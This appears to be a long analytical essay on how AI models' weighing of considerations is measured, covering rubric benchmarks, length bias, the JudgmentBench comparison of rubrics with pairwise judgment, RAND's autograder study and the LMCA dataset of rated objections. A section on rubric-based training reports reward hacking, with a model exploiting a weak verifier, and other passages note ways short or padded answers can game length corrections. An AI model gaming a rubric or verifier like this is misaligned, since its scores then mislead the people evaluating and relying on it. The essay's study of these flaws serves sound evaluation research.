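Logical Process had the lowest average score, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 72.8%. The average was only 47.9% in the models' *thinking traces*, the reasoning they write before answering. The traces are weaker evidence because companies with closed models tend to show only summaries of them.

Across the 14 models, the scores for Logical Process and Identifying in final answers have a correlation of 0.99, so the 64.9% may not measure weighing separately from finding considerations. Perhaps models that find considerations well also integrate them well. The Himalayan rubric suggests another explanation, which is that many criteria in both categories check whether an answer mentions something. A tester could find out by rescoring the answers on only those criteria that require a comparison or a justification.

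### Trying to repair the score

The simplest fix is to give the decisive criterion more points. In the bus example, the focused answer misses eight minor criteria worth 24 points in total, so the decisive criterion must be worth more than 24 for that answer to score higher. If the minor criteria were worth 1 point each, it would need to be worth more than 8. PRBench's scale allows a weight above 8, but MoReBench's stops at 3.

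*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, uses heavier weights to keep dangerous answers from scoring well. Its rubric gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, but deducts only 1 for failing a formatting criterion. Raw scores run from −58 to +92, a range of 150 points, and failing the safety criterion lowers the score by 11. An answer that failed only that criterion would still score (81 + 58)/150, or 93%, and WHBench classifies anything from 80% up as correct. A dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too, but the heavier weight doesn't guarantee a low score.

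A tester can make the decisive criterion *required*, so that an answer that misses it scores zero, however many minor points it lists. But the autograder's mistakes then have a larger effect on the score, much as strict rules for intelligence reports magnified small disagreements between raters. If a task has three required criteria, and the autograder has an independent 90% chance of marking each one correctly, an answer that meets all three passes only 73% of the time.

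The requirement has to specify the right criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, only sets a minimum number, giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. A similar rule requiring 4 of the bus rubric's 11 criteria would make the scoring worse, because the focused answer meets three and would get zero, while the list of minor points meets ten and would keep its 75%.

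Penalties for irrelevance work when the rubric writer can predict what a careless answer will include. PRBench gives the example of a criterion that deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. But the ten minor points in the bus example are all relevant, so such a penalty wouldn't apply to them. Penalties are also rare in MoReBench, where fewer than one criterion in ten carries negative points.

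Strictly limiting how many considerations an answer may discuss is more effective. If the bus answer may discuss only three, the best possible score is 16 with the decisive one and 9 without it. The advisor has to choose, as in a medical exam that allows only two tests. The score still doesn't show which of the three the advisor judges most important.

Criteria that require an ordering can show that. The bank rubric has one, worth 7 points, for using same-day borrowing before longer loans, but it concerns the order of actions, not the relative importance of considerations. A bus rubric could require an answer to say that access to jobs matters more to the decision than the benefit to visitors. It could also require the answer to say that the council should reject the plan if it wouldn't help residents reach jobs, which tests whether the advisor recognizes a pivotal consideration. An autograder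 could mark either criterion yes or no.

As with key features, the author must then defend the answer key. For the bus plan, the council's stated priorities might settle the order. For a dilemma on which moral philosophers disagree, the rubric can only check that the answer gives an order and reaches a conclusion that fits it. Testers should report ordering criteria separately, because if they are added to a long rubric, an answer can make up for bad priorities by mentioning more considerations.

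### Why longer answers score higher

Longer answers usually do better on rubrics. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers that the same judge had marked for the same question. In one set of questions, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, and in longer conversations the difference reached 3 places. But the answers also differed in content, so these results don't show that a judge would reward extra words that added nothing.

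*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found evidence that AI judges don't reward length itself. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher because they met more criteria. The median correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across six AI judges. But one group of answers averaged about 230 characters and another about 520, and their mean scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. All these answers were short, so the finding may not extend to policy memos.

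That result is reassuring about the autograders but not about the rubrics, because even a judge with no preference for long answers will give more points to an answer that covers more criteria. Asking models for shorter answers doesn't isolate the effect of length either. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers, and cautions that these requests change content as well as length.

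HealthBench Professional adjusts for length by subtracting 2.94 percentage points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. This can discourage padding, but it hardly discourages lists. In the bus rubric, a minor criterion is worth 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points, so mentioning one more thing that meets such a criterion raises the score unless it takes over 2,500 characters.

Still, adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench's hard conversations, the medical model KMed-31B wrote answers of about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies a steeper rate to these conversations, 7.84 points per 1,000 characters, which gives adjusted scores of 25.3% for KMed-31B and 41.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reversing the adjustment gives original scores of about 42% for KMed-31B and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

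MoReBench's length correction is harsher. It multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its answers in characters. In the ranking of final answers, this moves Claude Sonnet 4 from last place to first. A model could exploit the formula with very short answers. On the Himalayan rubric, a short answer that states a clear conclusion and avoids both faults earns 9 of 51 points, or 18%. If it is 100 characters long, its corrected score is 176, above the uncorrected maximum of 100.

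Developers also adapt their systems to these formulas. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for medical questions, sorted 525 answers to HealthBench Professional by length. Answers below 2,000 characters did worst, averaging 0.47, because they dropped content the rubric rewarded. Those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. That change in length alone reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. The shorter answers may well be more useful, but part of any gain in the score comes from the smaller penalty.

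### Training models on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics in training. A model writes answers, a *verifier* (another model) scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the rubric or the verifier.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated those two weaknesses in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

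With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising while the score from the three stronger judges leveled off. When this verifier newly marked a criterion as met in training on medical questions, all three judges rejected the mark 39% of the time at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

In about a third of the mistakes, the verifier accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In another fifth, it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. Rubrics that test weighing are prone to both mistakes. If a criterion asks whether an answer weighs research against a climber's safety, the verifier could accept an answer that mentions both without comparing them.

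A stronger verifier solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with it, but judges who saw no rubric preferred those of the original model. Training had improved completeness and scores on criteria that check whether something is present, while factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality had declined. All the rubrics had only positive points, so a wrong or irrelevant statement lowered the score only if it caused the answer to miss a criterion. Rubrics with well-chosen penalties might have worked better.

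Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a model's final answers averaged 683 tokens (pieces of words) before training, 364 after training with the paper's more general health criteria, and 425 after training with rubrics written by people. The researchers acknowledge that a short answer can still exploit a rubric. For example, a model could learn to mention ten considerations in ten brief sentences without getting any better at choosing among them.

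### When scholars prefer the model's answer

In SCRuB, a 2026 benchmark, scholars preferred models' answers to those of human experts. This is evidence that models can write answers that knowledgeable readers value, but we can't tell from it whether the scholars preferred the models' priorities, completeness or prose.

MoReBench's results give some reason to suspect that completeness raises scores. Experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words to test the rubrics, and these averaged 53% to 55%. The models' final answers averaged between 63% and 78%, though on a larger set of dilemmas. Length can't fully explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 63% with answers of about 2,070 characters, usually well under 500 words. The models may have fitted more considerations into each paragraph. An expert who thinks that Alex's safety settles the question has little reason to discuss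 the researchers' reputations, but the Himalayan rubric gives points for doing so.

Experts in other fields also leave things out. The specialists who answered WHBench's questions wrote 94 words on average, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A reader might reasonably prefer the longer answer because it explains more, even if both give the same advice. Asking readers to choose between whole answers avoids adding up rubric points, but the difference in length can still affect their choice.

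A tester could ask the expert and the model each for a recommendation and the one consideration that should decide it, in no more than 50 words. Scholars would then choose between the two answers without knowing who wrote which. If they still preferred the model's answer, neither completeness nor length could explain much of the preference. But the scholars would still be judging by their own priorities.

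## Rubric scores against pairwise comparison: the JudgmentBench experiment

*Comparative judgment* means asking people which of two answers is better and combining many such choices into a ranking. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested it against rubrics on 30 tasks of the kind that large US law firms do for business clients, such as explaining what a client may not do between signing and closing a merger. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

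The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed the rubrics. The rubrics also deducted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

### Making answers of known quality

The researchers created the differences in quality themselves. If they had treated either rubric scores or pairwise comparisons as the truth, that method would have won by definition.

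For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three levels. It was instructed to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer who took on a task saw one answer from each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no option to call a tie. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

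An attorney with over 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. As a second check, GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring levels. It preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. This check slightly biases the experiment toward pairwise comparison, because the levels had already passed a test that used that method. A check with rubrics might have failed, since when GPT-5.4 later scored the answers with Harvey's rubrics, the intermediate answers averaged 7.5 points, the good ones 7.6 and the excellent ones 7.3.

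### How choices become a ranking

Suppose 15 people compare three memos about the free buses. Ten prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to C. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Yang and colleagues used, gives each memo a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B)

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these choices exactly. A should beat B 4/6 of the time (10 of 15), B should beat C 2/3 of the time (10 of 15), and A should beat C 4/5 of the time (12 of 15). The ranking is A, B, C. Counting wins gives the same order here (22, 15 and 8), but the model also works when people have compared some pairs more often than others.

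The researchers fitted this model to the choices for each task and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and the intended order. For rubrics, they ranked the three levels by average score.

| | Comparison | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments favoring the intended answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks ranking excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
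| Tasks ranking good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks ranking excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Random guessing would get about 15 of 30 tasks right in each of those rows, so the rubrics did hardly better than chance. But the correlations overstate how much the methods differ for any one lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently had a 67% chance of choosing the intended answer, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, close to the 91% (82 of 90 pairs) that comparison got right. In a June 2026 talk on the study by Yang and colleagues, Russell Yang said that even judges who are right only 51% of the time would approach a perfect correlation if there were enough of them. But it would take more than 5,000 such judges to match the 17 lawyers.

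The 67% figure is therefore the relevant one for a firm that wants one partner to choose between two memos. As with the raters of intelligence reports, pooling judgments doesn't remove a preference that most of the judges share, such as a preference for longer memos.

The language models showed the same pattern. These are the shares of individual judgments that favored the intended answer, with tied rubric scores counting as half.

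| Judge | Comparison | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did, but it isn't necessarily a better judge of legal work. Another Claude model wrote the answers, and the two may apply similar standards for "excellent" work. Gemini also scored high, which suggests that this similarity isn't the whole explanation.

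### Why comparing might be easier than scoring

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of such choices in 1927, the *law of comparative judgment*. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around some average. The person prefers A to B whenever A makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the averages differ by *d*, both impressions have a standard deviation of σ, and *r* is the correlation between them, then

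probability of preferring A = Φ(*d* / (σ√(2 − 2*r*)))

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. Suppose *d* is 0.6σ. If the two impressions vary independently (*r* = 0), the person picks A 66% of the time. If they rise and fall together (*r* = 0.8), the figure is 83%, because whatever affects both impressions cancels out. A lawyer who is in a bad mood, or who thinks the client wanted a short email, may think less of both memos without changing which one looks better.

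That advantage is smaller here because each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three answers to a task, so a strict lawyer was strict with all three. Comparison can still help if seeing two answers together makes their differences easier to notice.

Rubric scores can also show a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks on individual criteria. Twenty marks may then contain little more information than one opinion. But raters also give their overall impression in a pairwise comparison, so a halo effect would make the two methods agree more and is unlikely to explain why their results differ so much.

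Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation: experienced lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to write down in advance. If so, the most experienced lawyers should do best at comparison, but they did worst. Lawyers with 20 years or more of experience chose the intended answer 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance. It could also mean that the senior lawyers knew something the researchers had left out of their instructions to Claude, much as experienced doctors scored badly on checklists that rewarded questions they had learned to skip.

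### Prioritization, polish and length

None of the six qualities is about putting the most important consideration first. "Judgment" is the closest in name, but the instructions define it as how decisively the answer takes positions, and an answer could be decisive about the wrong thing. "Completeness" means coverage, and an excellent answer was supposed to cover more.

The six qualities also rose and fell together, so we can't tell from the main experiment which of them the lawyers noticed. The researchers later had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs in which the qualities were mixed, so that an answer might be excellent on nuance but intermediate on precision. Pairwise comparison again did better than rubric scoring, by 58% to 45%. The intended winner was still the answer with the higher average across the qualities, whether or not it had its priorities right.

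To see how much the better answers owed to their greater length, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in a follow-up with 300 comparisons, so that the excellent answers became the shorter ones. The share of comparisons that the excellent answers won fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Let *Q* be the advantage from quality and *L* the advantage from length, and suppose that the reversal changes only the sign of *L*:

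50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Then *L* is 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. With equal lengths, the excellent answers would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points), and cutting an excellent answer may remove useful analysis. Still, this result is the strongest evidence against the view that the lawyers were recognizing good judgment. They took about two minutes to choose, and some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages.

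Other research suggests that comparison gives style more influence than scoring does. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers, rewrote the one an AI judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The judge reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when comparing the answers directly, but in only 9% when scoring each separately from 1 to 7. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores were the same 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparison produced a tie in at most 7% of cases, even though the judges could call one.

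Those judges were four open models that are now out of date, and people may behave differently. But the result helps explain both experiments. A comparison magnifies small differences, which helps if one answer misses a clause in a contract but hurts if one just sounds more confident. People may also look for different things when they compare answers than when they rate them singly, which is how *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) explains its results. Its annotators rated answers either one at a time or in pairs, on the same scale, and the two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons.

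### Would better rubrics have won?

Harvey's rubrics were poorly suited to telling these answers apart. Compared criterion by criterion, excellent and intermediate answers got the same points 75% of the time. The excellent answer got more points 14% of the time and fewer 11% of the time. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A capable model may cover the basic points even when its instructions ask for intermediate work, in which case completeness criteria would show little difference between the answers.

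The penalties caused a separate problem for GPT-5.4. From the lowest level to the highest, its answers earned more positive points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also lost more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores would have put excellent above intermediate in 25 of the 30 tasks instead of 11. The lawyers' scores would have done so in 19 tasks, up only slightly from 17.

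*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) shows that a rubric can outperform direct comparison. GPT-5.5 judged 136 pairs of comments on student essays. It agreed with experts' preferences on 78.7% of pairs when it compared the comments directly, and on 91.9% when it checked each comment against yes-or-no criteria written for the assignment and tied to the essay. The task was narrower than legal advice, and the rubric was measured by how well it predicted the experts' own comparisons. Even so, the result rules out any general claim that comparison is the better method for AI judges.

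### RAND's attempt to improve the grader

A tester who keeps the rubric can still try to improve how a model applies it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares five ways to do this. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric at once. The second first has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The third marks each item on a list separately, and the fourth breaks a general rubric into weighted subcriteria. The fifth uses software to tune the instructions on artificial examples.

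The researchers tried these with five models on answers that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. For the split rubric, the first two rows use weighted subcriteria and the last two use separate items.

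| Material | Whole rubric | Rewritten | Split | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

The elaborate methods rarely helped and sometimes made results much worse. Faulty instructions may explain some of this. With the tuned prompt, four different models had exactly the same error on the DNA records, 18.8%, possibly because the prompt led them all to give nearly every record the same score. Splitting the rubric did seem to help smaller models with the biology answers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

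GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric also did at least as well as people without expertise. On essays, its error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs after adjusting for differences between graders. On biology, the gap was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. Only three people graded each set, and all five models are old. Dev and colleagues recommend the whole-rubric method, which is also the cheapest, as the default.

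As with the autograders on PRBench, agreement with experts shows that a model can apply a rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric is good. On the legal tasks, a model that exactly reproduced the lawyers' rubric scores would have a correlation of 0.150 with the intended order.

### What a preference leaves out

Pairwise comparison has drawbacks too. If 12 of 15 people prefer memo A to memo C, C's writer learns that it lost but not whether it missed a consideration, misjudged one or was badly written. The winner may also be poor, since one of three bad memos would still rank first. A rubric at least shows which criteria an answer failed. Yang and colleagues accept these drawbacks, and suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons or inferring people's criteria from their choices.

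The time saved also depends on the number of answers. At the median speed, three answers take about 6 minutes to compare in all three pairs and about 14 minutes to score. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which take about 86 minutes to compare, while scoring the ten answers takes 47. Comparing every pair stops being quicker at six answers, so with more than six, a tester would have to compare only some of the pairs to save time.

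A single ranking can hide disagreement as well. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed on which was better only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different versions. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026), a newer benchmark, is built on the preferences of several attorneys per task. It treats disagreement among them as potentially reasonable and proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney, so a client who cares most about speed could use the leaderboard of a lawyer with the same priorities.

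Pairwise comparison could test weighing more directly by using the two free-bus advisors described at the start, who list the same five considerations but stress opposite ones. A tester could make their answers equally long, give the better prose to the advisor with the wrong priorities, and see which answer people choose.

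## Rating objections by centrality and strength: the LMCA dataset

The lawyers in the JudgmentBench experiment chose between whole memos, so their choices don't show what they thought of any single point. A tester can instead ask experts to rate one objection at a time, judging how important the claim it attacks is and how much damage the objection does. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of such ratings, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), for testing language models.

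The dataset covers what Cooper and colleagues call *conceptual* questions, such as whether people have free will. People can't look up the answers and don't agree on a method for finding them, but arguments still help. The main idea is that people who disagree about the right conclusion may still agree on how good an objection is.

Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could object that most people's moral judgments seem to depend on more than consequences in some cases, such as the puzzles about runaway trolleys. Or he could object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but it relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute. If Alice first says that she is only discussing finite cases, the infinity objection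 becomes almost irrelevant. A reader can compare the objections in this way without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

### The seven ratings

Each item in the dataset pairs a *position* (a claim or an argument) with a *critique* of it. Raters give the critique seven scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
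| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A centrality of 0.5 means that refuting the attacked claims would halve a believer's confidence in the position. Suppose a position holds that *X* and *Y* are independent and each 50% likely, and that either one would establish *Z*. The chance of *Z* is then 75%. If *X* is false, the chance of *Z* drops by a third, to 50%, so an attack on *X* alone has a centrality of about 0.33. An attack on both *X* and *Y* has a centrality of 1. Centrality therefore depends on what else supports the position, just as a consideration can be pivotal on one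 list and not on another.

Strength multiplied by centrality measures how much the critique refutes the whole position. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and someone who had fully believed the position should now be 75% confident in it. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall rating. A perfect refutation in a muddled, error-filled text might get only 0.5 overall.

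Several rules deal with objections that sound better than they are. An appeal to authority adds nothing to an objection's strength. The remark that a policy "could have other downsides" also adds nothing, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that it could. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in".

Under the rating rules, adding bad arguments to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually leaves its strength times centrality unchanged. A critique with nine bad arguments and one good one will therefore usually have the same product as the good argument alone. That makes sense as a measure of damage to the position, since a good objection still holds when a bad one follows it. But it also gives full credit to a critic who lists everything and can't tell which point matters, and only the other ratings penalize this.

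### A sound objection that is only partly central

One position in the dataset is an argument for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. One claimed advantage is that voters can express their preferences honestly without thinking about strategy. In the critique's example, a voter likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. The most honest vote seems to be for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically.

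| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

All four raters found the critique clear and almost entirely correct, yet none gave it more than 0.35 overall. The position also relies on the claims that approval voting is simple and that it prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote, and the critique addresses neither. A model that rated objections only by how well they were argued would score this one far too high. A test of weighing should measure something close to the ability to see that a correct point shouldn't decide the matter.

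### An objection that fails

The dataset's other main example concerns the old philosophical problem of whether a claim about what ought to be can follow from claims about what is. The position offers this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Another critique objects to premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

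Claude Opus 4 rated the failed critique 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. It acknowledged that premise 1 was "grammatically descriptive" but argued that the belief reported in the premise brought in moral content.

This is a good test item because both critiques open with nearly the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by style. Opus 4 misjudged the strength of the failed critique, rating it 0.9 when the experts rated it 0 or 0.1. But it agreed with all three experts that the critique's centrality was 1, so the mistake had nothing to do with importance. An advisor could make the same mistake while knowing exactly which claims its conclusion depended on.

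The experts' near-perfect score for the better critique is also open to question. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 implies nothing about morality unless Aunt Dahlia has a moral belief, and that only premise 1 establishes that she has one. Colleagues may agree closely on an objection that other philosophers would dispute.

### Turning ratings into a score

Cooper and colleagues scored models mainly by *weighted pairwise ranking error*. For every two critiques of the same position, they checked whether the model's overall ratings put the two in the same order as the human's ratings did. The error is zero if the order matches, the difference between the two human ratings if it is reversed, and half that difference if the model rated the critiques equally. They averaged these errors over all the pairs for a position, then over positions.

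Suppose an expert and a model rate three critiques as follows.

| Critique | Human rating | Model rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The model correctly puts A and B above C, but it wrongly puts B above A. The penalty for that mistake is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which comes to 0.13 when divided by the three pairs. If the human ratings of A and B had been 0.52 and 0.50, the penalty for the same mistake would have been only 0.02/3, or less than 0.01. Spearman's rank correlation, described at the start, treats the two mistakes alike.

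The method ignores how high the ratings are, so it doesn't penalize an advisor that would abandon every plan because it rates every objection as nearly fatal. A model that rated the three critiques 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would have an error of zero, even though the expert considered one of them almost worthless.

Measuring the distance between human and model ratings would catch this fault, but it also rewards guessing the average rating, which requires no understanding of the arguments. Most critiques in the dataset are weak, with an average overall rating of a bit over 0.3. Only a few of the best models had a smaller average squared error than they would have had by answering with that average every time.

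### Why centrality is never scored alone

Centrality is the rating that comes closest to measuring importance, but Cooper and colleagues multiply it by strength before using it for scoring. Raters often can't tell which of the two is low.

Suppose a critic argues that approval voting is bad because it fails a certain criterion, which the critic calls extremely important. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. We could read the critique as an attack on the whole case for approval voting, which makes it central but weak. Or we could read it only as showing that approval voting fails the criterion, which makes it strong but not central. The product of centrality and strength is low either way. In the table above, Finnveden and Cooper disagreed about both ratings, but their products differed by only 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found such cases so common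 that the raters didn't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength separately.

Multiplying centrality by strength makes the scores more reliable but hides which of the two is low, and an advisor needs to know that. For example, two objections to the free-bus plan could both have a product of 0.2. One cites a small survey to argue that free fares wouldn't help residents without cars reach jobs. Its centrality is 1, because the plan fails without that benefit, but its strength is only 0.2. The other proves that the plan would do nothing for visitors. If the council treats that benefit as minor, this objection might have a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0.2. The council should respond to the two differently. A better survey is worth paying for because it could show that the plan fails, while further research on visitors would waste money.

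A tester could measure centrality separately from strength by stipulating that the attacked claim is false and asking how much of the position is left. Cooper and colleagues mention that some questions on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, do something similar by asking which statement an argument assumes, or which one would refute it if true. These questions have agreed answers, but they treat a claim as either essential or not, so they can't show whether someone can tell a fairly important claim from a minor one.

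### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues also measured the average distance between two sets of ratings, where lower is better. Half of the distance comes from the overall rating, a fifth from strength times centrality, and the rest from the other four ratings. For very unclear critiques, it uses only clarity and the overall rating. The table compares three raters and GPT-5, the best model at the time, with Emery Cooper's first ratings.

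| Rater | Critiques rated | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The human raters were clearly closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though not by a huge margin.

In a more thorough check, these four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Their first ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.081 to 0.127. Their final ratings differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069, and GPT-5's by 0.169. The raters were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, but after such long discussions their ratings may have converged for other reasons too. Each rater also has a small advantage over GPT-5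 because their own ratings count toward the average.

The discussions support the idea behind the dataset. Raters with opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on its strength. Differences in interpretation caused more trouble than differences in philosophical belief. The raters narrowed nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but a gap of 0.3 is still larger than the difference between a critique that poses a significant problem (0.5) and one that does fairly little damage (0.25).

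Three disagreements remained large. In one, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary, to spread wealth and public services more evenly. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. All four raters gave the critique a centrality of 1, but their strength ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.70 and their overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about whether someone proposing such a policy would already have considered the loss of autonomy.

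This critique raises a competing value and claims that it should take priority, without disputing any fact or step in the reasoning. Of all the paper's examples, it looks the most like the weighing an advisor has to do, and the experts' overall ratings differ most on it. One example proves little, but it suggests that experts may agree in their ratings mainly when an objection is about logic or evidence. Cooper and colleagues could check this by sorting the critiques into those that find a flaw in an argument and those that raise a rival consideration, then reporting agreement for each kind.

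### One main rater, and clues in the writing

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and the main ranking of models used only her ratings. A model's score in that ranking therefore measures how closely its judgment resembles hers. Cooper was careful, but her first ratings of the 52 critiques still differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she checked her own work, the difference fell to 0.077.

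Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses mistakes that appear in both her ratings and the models' ratings, so it may have raised the models' scores slightly.

A model could beat chance just by recognizing machine-written prose. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it wouldn't be hard to score well "in meaningless ways". Apart from some early cases, the raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess.

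A simple check would be to have models rate the critiques without seeing the positions, since nobody can judge how central a claim is to an argument they haven't read. Some critiques quote the position or contain obvious errors, so a model would probably still do somewhat better than chance. But if it did nearly as well without the positions as with them, the test would be measuring something other than centrality.

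### Results from 2025

The 2025 ranking used 856 pairs of critiques of 255 positions. These are some of the results.

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

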